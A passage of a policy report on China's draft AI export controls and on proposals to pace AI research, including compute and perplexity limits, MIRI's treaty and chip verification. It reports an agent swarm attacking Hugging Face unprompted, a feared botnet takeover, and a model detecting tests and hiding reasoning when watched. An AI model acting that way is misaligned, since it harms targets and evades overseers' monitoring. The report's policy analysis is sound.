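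In their reviews of the draft's entries, Jincheng Tongda & Neal and Akin both list training on important data separately from model size. A two-trillion-parameter model would therefore need a licence even if its developer had used only public web pages, and a small model would need one if its developer had trained it on important data and offered it as a service. Chinese regulators define important data broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Models trained on "core data", a more sensitive category, and offered as a service could not leave China at all.

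Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe two exclusions from the important-data condition. A model is excluded if anyone can lawfully obtain the important data it was trained on. It is also excluded if such data make up no more than 0.1 percent of its training data, but then the developer must take safety measures, prevent the model from repeating the data, and show that the data did not substantially improve the model's skill at core research in the field. For a model trained on 30 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), 0.1 percent would be 30 billion tokens, enough to fill several hundred thousand books, if officials measure the share that way. A model that qualifies for either exclusion can still need a licence because of its size, computing power or rank.

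### Which models cross the thresholds

Apart from the data condition, an advanced model would need a licence if it met any one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten for some important ability or measure when the company exports it.

A standard estimate of training compute is six operations for each active parameter and each training token. Many Chinese developers use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small part of the network is active for any one token. Take a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, trained on 30 trillion tokens:

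6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴

This is 9 percent of the compute threshold. The developer would need about 333 trillion tokens to reach it with the same design. But the model would still need a licence because it has more than two trillion parameters.

The next table compares this model with three others, assuming 30 trillion training tokens for each. The last row is China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview. *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (unwire.hk, 2026) describes its design.

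| Model | Active parameters | Training operations | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 trillion parameters | 50 billion | 9 × 10²⁴ | Yes, for size |
| 2.4 trillion parameters | All | 4.3 × 10²⁶ | Yes, for size and compute |
| 1.9 trillion parameters | 50 billion | 9 × 10²⁴ | Only for rank or training data |
| Xing4.1-Preview, 285 billion parameters | 17 billion | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | Only for rank or training data |

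No Chinese model would have met the compute test when the draft came out. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's estimates, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold. The ministries probably took that threshold from foreign rules, since it also appears in a 2023 American executive order, the rescinded control on model weights and a Californian law. Four Chinese models met the size test of two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. More should follow, because Alibaba said in September that it planned models with five to ten trillion parameters. But a developer could avoid the size test by deliberately keeping a model just under two trillion.

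The ranking test is harder to avoid, but also harder to apply. It covers overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide use, safety and training efficiency, and the ministries have not chosen an organisation to do the ranking. If each measure had its own list, as many as 50 models worldwide could be in a top ten, and rival rankings would add more. Because the test applies at the time of export, a company refused a licence in March might be able to export the same model in July if ten better ones had appeared by then.

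### Registration and the wait for a final text

The licence rules are still a proposal, but a registration requirement in the same announcement took effect at once. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register with the commerce ministry before they export any of the 40 technologies, including exports already under way. They must register if they sell the technology abroad, license it to a foreign user, or let a foreigner take ownership or control of it, and the ministry can add other cases. Registration is not a request for permission, and exporters must judge for themselves whether the requirement applies.

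ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with interim registration. Registration gives the ministry a record of who is exporting what before it decides what to license, so it is a kind of research monitoring aimed at China's own companies. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases or to code shared within a company. The rule on foreign control would cover deals like Meta's attempt to buy Manus, a Chinese AI company that had moved to Singapore. Beijing had to use a security review to reverse that purchase.

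DeepSeek and MiniMax registered under the system and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to a social media account run by the state broadcaster and cited in 聯合新聞網's *大陸兩大AI模型 開放海外授權*. State media have an interest in reassuring foreign users, but anyone can check both companies' releases by trying to download them.

Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. The ministries do not seem to have published a final catalogue or a revised draft in the weeks that followed, and the revision completed in 2023 suggests that they could take a while. The draft of that revision, which Hong Kong's Trade and Industry Department circulated to businesses, came out on 30 December 2022, with comments due by 28 January. The final version appeared almost a year later, on 21 December 2023.

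That revision also became milder. The draft would have added seven technologies, but the final catalogue added four. Duan, Lu and colleagues (2024) note in *因时而变*, a commentary for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, that officials narrowed some of the new entries after hearing from industry. This time too, some companies warned the government in July that the strictest ideas could slow Chinese AI, according to 聯合新聞網's *中國也打算緊縮AI與晶片技術出口管制 限制海外下載「模型權重」*, a summary of a *Financial Times* report. But the new revision may not be softened in the same way, because it expands the catalogue, while the earlier one was mainly meant to shorten it.

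### What Chinese developers changed

By mid-November several Chinese companies were releasing models with weaker skills at attacking software. The journalists Ding and Anderson report that Tencent removed some of these skills from Hy4 before releasing it that month, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its newest Qwen model without the weights. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before releasing the model's weights in August.

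The draft was probably only one reason for these changes. Z.ai acted two months before the announcement, although it had taken part in the ministry's July talks about possible limits. Alibaba had already kept its best model closed in the spring, apparently for commercial reasons, as Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* explains. The companies also had evidence of misuse. In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

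Outsiders would need the unmodified models to measure how much skill the companies removed. Leaving attack methods out of the training data should work better than teaching a model to refuse, because users who have the weights can often train a refusal away. But those users can also teach the model the missing material. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that the approach was a good compromise between cost and effectiveness but could not remove all the risk.

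Open releases continued after the comment period. In late November China Telecom published the weights of Xing4.1-Preview, trained on 8,192 Huawei processors. That model is well below the size threshold, so its release is weak evidence of how the ministries would treat a larger one. ChinaTalk expected the draft to encourage companies to release their largest models early, since the final rules would not cover anything already public. Alibaba instead held back its largest Qwen model.

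### Why Beijing proposed the controls

The commerce ministry says it wants to keep AI safe and under human control, and to stop criminals and other non-state groups from using it to attack important systems. It says the measures are routine and do not target any particular country. Foreign and Hong Kong commentators mostly see a contest with the United States. The Taiwanese report *陸收緊AI大模型技術出口 反擊美國封鎖人工智慧晶片* (聯合新聞網) presents the draft as retaliation for American chip controls. The Hong Kong commentary *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (HK01) welcomes it as a way to guard national assets and gain bargaining power now that China leads in some fields.

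Each explanation fits part of the list. Fear of misuse could explain the bans on malicious code and dangerous pathogen techniques, but not the controls on efficient solar cells. Protecting Chinese industry explains those controls, along with the chip designs and the rule on foreign takeovers. It does not explain why the ministry would approve open releases almost automatically, since anyone in the world can then copy the weights. ChinaTalk points out that Xi Jinping treats protecting intellectual property as part of national security, so officials may see little need to choose between the two aims.

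Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, suggests that Beijing is showing it could cut off the supply of models, without doing so now. This explains the generous exemptions better than retaliation or fear of misuse does. An automatic licence is little burden on companies today, but it requires them to file, and a government that receives every filing can later start refusing some. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute has said it is unclear what the promised fast approval would mean in practice. If the ministry delayed or refused an open release, its choice of model would reveal more about its motives than the draft does. Refusing a model unusually good at attacking software would support the official explanation, while refusing one that was merely popular abroad would suggest commercial or political aims.

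## Proposals to limit capabilities research, and how compliance would be checked

Export law can stop a company from sending a training method abroad, but not from discovering the method or using it at home. In 2025 and 2026, several groups proposed limits on AI research itself. The mildest would only prepare governments and companies to slow it down later. The strictest would ban much of it worldwide and have inspectors interview scientists about their work.

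### Thresholds for automated research

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do the research that produces the next AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The request fits many possible policies, so endorsing it did not commit either company to a particular limit.

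The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has tried to turn the request into a policy. Under its proposal, experts would first identify which kinds of automated research carry severe risks and set thresholds for them, though IFP does not say where the thresholds should lie. If research crossed a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move computing power and staff to other work, such as running existing models for more customers, building applications, making AI safer or helping society withstand its effects. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would write guidelines on rapid improvements in capability, with a budget of at least $84 million a year.

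The conditional form has a political advantage, because experts who disagree about how close full automation is could accept the same threshold, which would restrict little if nobody reached it. IFP cites a simple forecast by METR, which tests AI systems, that AI will do over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the opposing case, that AI still automates only short pieces of research and each further advance may take more resources than the last. Both sides would first have to agree on a measurement, and the existing ones conflict. Anthropic's own tests show capabilities growing faster since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's showed no acceleration as of August 2026.

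It would also be hard to check that a company had moved its resources. If it switches 20,000 chips from automated research to serving customers, the building and the electricity bill may look the same, because the same chips can do both jobs. Customers' payments can buy more chips for research, and work meant to make a model more reliable often makes it more capable too. IFP recommends a consortium to develop verification technology and a data centre whose use outsiders can fully check.

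### Amodei's two essays

In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further and called on companies to improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He feared that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

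His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders check compliance with a limit but does not set one.

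In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI), and pacing. This would give legislators some of the decisions that the September plan left to companies. Anthropic says it has taken first steps towards following the framework voluntarily. Amodei still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job.

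The value of a pause depends largely on what developers would do with the extra time. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks another year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk. He gives a reason why the time would be more useful now than in 2023, but does not show that a year or two would be enough.

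### A common limit on prediction error

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a way to measure when developers should stop. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that they should compare models by how well they predict data. A model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the token that actually came next the probability *p*ᵢ, its average error over *N* tokens is

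*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ɴ)

*L* is the log-perplexity, so the perplexity is e^*L*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Assuming natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of 2.7, which means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-4 scored about 0.91. OpenAI saw strong skills in mathematics and cybersecurity emerge below 0.8, and Pachocki expects further major abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, though he does not know which.

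Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them will cross until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* explains why a successor may be necessary. Testers found that OpenAI's Astra model detected about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told somebody was reading it. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he did not set a first limit or a date.

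To make his case, Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores, which companies normally treat as trade secrets. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI measured them on a fixed sample of company code kept out of training. Pachocki acknowledged that competitors would see more clearly where OpenAI stands, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and then improved sharply. A rival that had stopped investing in pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict data) now has evidence that large gains are still possible, though the scores don't show how to achieve them.

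Models became far more capable between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though perplexity stayed flat. Most of the gains came from later stages of training and longer reasoning, which hardly affect perplexity, so a limit on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of them. Pachocki acknowledges this problem and wants other measurements as well. A perplexity limit does have one advantage over a limit on computing power, which is that perplexity reflects improvements from better algorithms.

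Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with a total error of 600. If one splits the page into 600 tokens and the other into 800, their errors per token are 1.0 and 0.75, so the second may appear to have crossed the limit when the first has not. Evaluators could correct this by dividing the total error by the number of characters. They would also need a common test text that no developer had trained on, which an outside body could keep private.

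### A treaty to postpone superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, is much less hopeful about what developers can do in a year or two. In November 2025 its Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty to stop anyone building artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks) until somebody knows how to do it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says that learning how could take decades. They argue that nobody can directly set the goals of an AI produced by current training methods, and that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable.

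The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council, which could later admit other states. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither. These limits are low by current standards. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and China's proposed threshold for an export licence is 100 times the treaty's threshold for banning training. People could keep using existing AI.

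A limit on computing power weakens as algorithms improve. RAND reported that the computing needed for a given level of performance was halving every eight months. If that continued, two years from now a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 8 × 10²⁴ today, which is twice what R1 needed. The coalition would have to keep lowering its threshold or stop algorithms from improving, so the draft also restricts research.

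The proposed treaty would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence and research that makes compliance harder to verify. A training method that halves the computing power needed for a language model would presumably fall under the first ban. A way to train such a model on thousands of home computers would fall under the second, even if it didn't make the model more capable, because inspectors could no longer find the chips. Research into how models work would be harder to classify.

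Scher and colleagues want few governments to have a say in amendments, so that the coalition can respond quickly to new methods. They say negotiators could change the computing thresholds, and that the coalition could change them again once the treaty was in force. Quick revision is useful when nobody can predict which methods will matter. But giving so few governments a say would also allow two governments to decide what scientists in a hundred other countries may study.

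The bans would cover neuroscience and robotics research only where it advanced AI in general or interfered with verification. A laboratory could probably keep recording how mice learn new skills without forgetting old ones, but using the finding to build a better learning algorithm for large models might be illegal. The bans would not cover brain implants for patients or motors and gears for robots. UBTech could keep using the R1-based model in its humanoid robots, but nobody could train a new model for robots at that scale. The drone group from the first section could train its small network without permission, unless its training method also worked for much larger networks.

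Each member state would use its own laws against researchers who broke the ban. The coalition could use export controls on chips and chipmaking supplies, economic sanctions and visa bans against states that refused to join or cheated. If these failed, it would disrupt the development of superintelligence by other means. Disrupting a project in a nuclear-armed state could start a war, so this threat is much more credible against small countries than against either of the treaty's leaders.

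### Finding the chips and questioning the scientists

Scher and colleagues propose verifying compliance mainly through hardware. Coalition states would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the few factories that make them, and monitor what owners do with them. They would find chips by combining company reports, supply records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Monitors would have to tell whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. The United States and China could each make their own checks, because neither would trust the other's word.

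They argue that this is practical because frontier training needs thousands of chips. A training run at the treaty's limits needs far fewer. A modern AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which training might use 40 percent. At that rate, 1,000 chips would take about a month to perform 10²⁴ operations, and 100 chips would take a little under ten months. A single server with eight chips could reach the lower threshold of 10²² operations in about five weeks. Inspectors would therefore have to account for quite small numbers of chips, including many already sold.

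Research leaves even less evidence for inspectors to find, because a scientist can work out an algorithm on a whiteboard and test it on a small model. To detect such work, Scher and colleagues propose interviews and whistleblower protections, among other means. An inspector could question members of a group separately and compare their accounts, which would work better for a project of 200 people than for two friends working together.

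| Proposal | Who decides | What it would limit | When the limit applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, July 2026 | Governments, at a later date | Nothing yet | If slowing down becomes necessary |
| IFP's thresholds | The US government, with expert advice | Risky kinds of automated research | When research crosses a threshold |
| Amodei's September plan | Companies, then governments | The rate of unchecked progress | Once companies agree |
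| Amodei's November outline | Legislators | Full recursive self-improvement, among other things | Once a law passes |
| Pachocki's common limits | Developers together | Training beyond an agreed score | Until monitoring reaches a milestone |
| MIRI's draft treaty | A council led by the United States and China | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | As soon as the treaty is in force |

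### What open sources could add

The draft treaty lists open-source intelligence among the ways to locate chips. Procurement notices, building permits and power contracts can point to an undeclared data centre. Job adverts can reveal that an institute is recruiting specialists in large-scale training, as Qiyuan Lab's adverts revealed its interest in neuroscience. Published papers show who has the relevant skills and occasionally report a training run above the limit, though many omit the amount of computing used.

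Published evidence, such as a procurement notice, costs little to collect, and any member state can check it. A government that accuses another of cheating may have to keep an intercepted call secret to protect its source, but it can show everyone a procurement notice. This matters most for small countries, which would otherwise have to accept American or Chinese claims.

Open sources would not reveal a group that rented computing power through a shell company or bought chips before tracking began, nor would they reveal most ideas. Hiring will become a weaker sign of research activity as AI agents do more of the work, because a laboratory that once needed 50 new engineers may need only more computing time. A ban would also leave any watchboard without papers on the banned subjects, whether or not the research had stopped.

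### A group that stops publishing

Suppose that, a year after the treaty takes effect, a university group that used to publish a paper every two months on cheaper ways to train language models has published nothing for eight months. In 1942, Flyorov correctly inferred that a secret atomic bomb programme existed because papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing across the whole field. But a single group may stop publishing for many reasons, including compliance with the treaty.

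| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The group obeyed the ban and changed its subject | New grants, course pages or conference talks on something else |
| Its leader fell ill, retired or took another job | Staff pages, a new affiliation, students with a new supervisor |
| Its funding ended | The end date in a grant database, no new students |
| A company or a patent application is delaying the papers | Industrial funding, then a published patent application, usually after 18 months |
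| It is working on one long study, or journals have rejected its papers | Continued talks and teaching, and eventually a paper |
| An army or intelligence agency has taken over the work | Members who keep their posts but vanish from conferences, adverts that require security clearance |
| It is hiding banned research | Chips or electricity that its declared work does not need, conflicting answers in interviews, a whistleblower |

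To find out why a research group has stopped publishing, an analyst would start with staff pages and grant databases, which are quick to check and will often give the answer. The halt alone is weak evidence of secret research. Suppose ten of 1,000 groups secretly do banned research. Eight of those ten stop publishing, but so do 10 percent of the other 990, for ordinary reasons. Of the 107 groups that stopped, only about one in 13 is hiding banned research.

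Suppose analysts then search for unexplained chip purchases, and find them for half of the eight guilty groups and 4 percent of the 99 innocent ones. That leaves about eight groups, four of them guilty. Even odds justify an interview or an inspection, but not a penalty. The search would still have missed six of the ten guilty groups, because four bought nothing visible and two kept publishing harmless papers as cover.

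### Boundaries and academic freedom

Critics object that nobody can say exactly what these proposals would limit. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier of AI, although he still prefers "pacing" to "pause" as an aim. To address this problem, IFP proposes setting thresholds through careful analysis, and Pachocki proposes tracking a number. MIRI's limits on computing power are exact, and developers can estimate in advance whether a planned run will exceed them, but its test for research has no numerical limit. A scientist may not know whether an idea advances AI towards superintelligence until she has tried it, and trying it may break the law.

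This uncertainty would be a serious problem for universities. Under the exemption for small training runs, a professor with eight chips would not need permission to train a model, but she could still break the research ban by finding a better algorithm. In the United States, a ban on publishing her paper would also face the free-speech objection that Bernstein raised against encryption rules, whereas a ban on large training runs would restrict conduct more than speech. Scher and colleagues reply that their restrictions target a narrow class of work. They accept that bans are usually a poor way to deal with dangerous technology, but make an exception for superintelligence because they think a mistake could be irreversible. Readers who think the risk is far below 10 percent will find this exception hard to justify.

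### Rediscovery and defection

If one laboratory abandons a line of research, another may pursue it, and this becomes more likely as the number of capable groups grows (the unilateralist's curse). Scher and colleagues therefore want every country to take part. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. The six-month estimate is close to the lags that analysts measured between open and closed models in 2026.

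The treaty is more vulnerable to rediscovery by people using existing AI. It would leave current models in use, and AI agents can already do most of the engineering in a research project. Somebody could ask these agents to look for better algorithms, and a monitor that only checked whether chips were being used to run models or to train them would see permitted use. To detect this, inspectors would need to know what users asked the models to do, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

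Companies and countries may also cheat, or refuse to slow down first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem for companies. Suppose, for example, that two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gains 1. Each company gains 1 more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 2. An agreement changes this only if the expected penalty for racing exceeds 1. If inspectors catch a quarter of violations, the penalty for each one caught has to exceed 4.

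Companies face almost no penalty for breaking voluntary promises. 80,000 Hours points out that since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. Amodei would rely on embedded evaluators to detect violations, but would have to leave most penalties to governments. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants chip controls and better protection against model theft, to keep China from taking the lead during a slowdown.

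That condition makes Chinese cooperation less likely. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American dominance, and that President Trump also rejected a slowdown. MIRI's draft offers China an equal role in governing the treaty, which addresses the Chinese complaint but would give up the American lead. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. IFP recommends that the two governments use their new dialogue on AI to prepare verification measures, which would be useful if they later changed their minds.

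### Surveillance and lost benefits

A state that can locate every AI chip and question every AI researcher could also use these powers to stop scientists from emigrating, punish critics or copy a rival's methods during an inspection. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would create some openings for authoritarian rule and might expose sensitive information. They think the danger is greater on the present course, where more powerful AI could make mass surveillance easier, but they don't estimate either risk. IFP requires that its policies not create a regulatory system likely to be misused, and most of its proposed checks concern hardware rather than people.

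Slowing research would also delay any benefits from the next models. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so by his estimate a long stop would mean many deaths that could have been prevented. 80,000 Hours replies that people have barely begun to use existing models, and could keep applying them to science and medicine during a slowdown. IFP adds that moving chips and engineers from automated research to applications might spread the benefits sooner. The harm from a slowdown therefore depends on whether doctors and scientists are mainly waiting for more capable models, or for the time, data and laboratories to use present ones. Even a drug that a model designs quickly still has to pass clinical trials, which take years.
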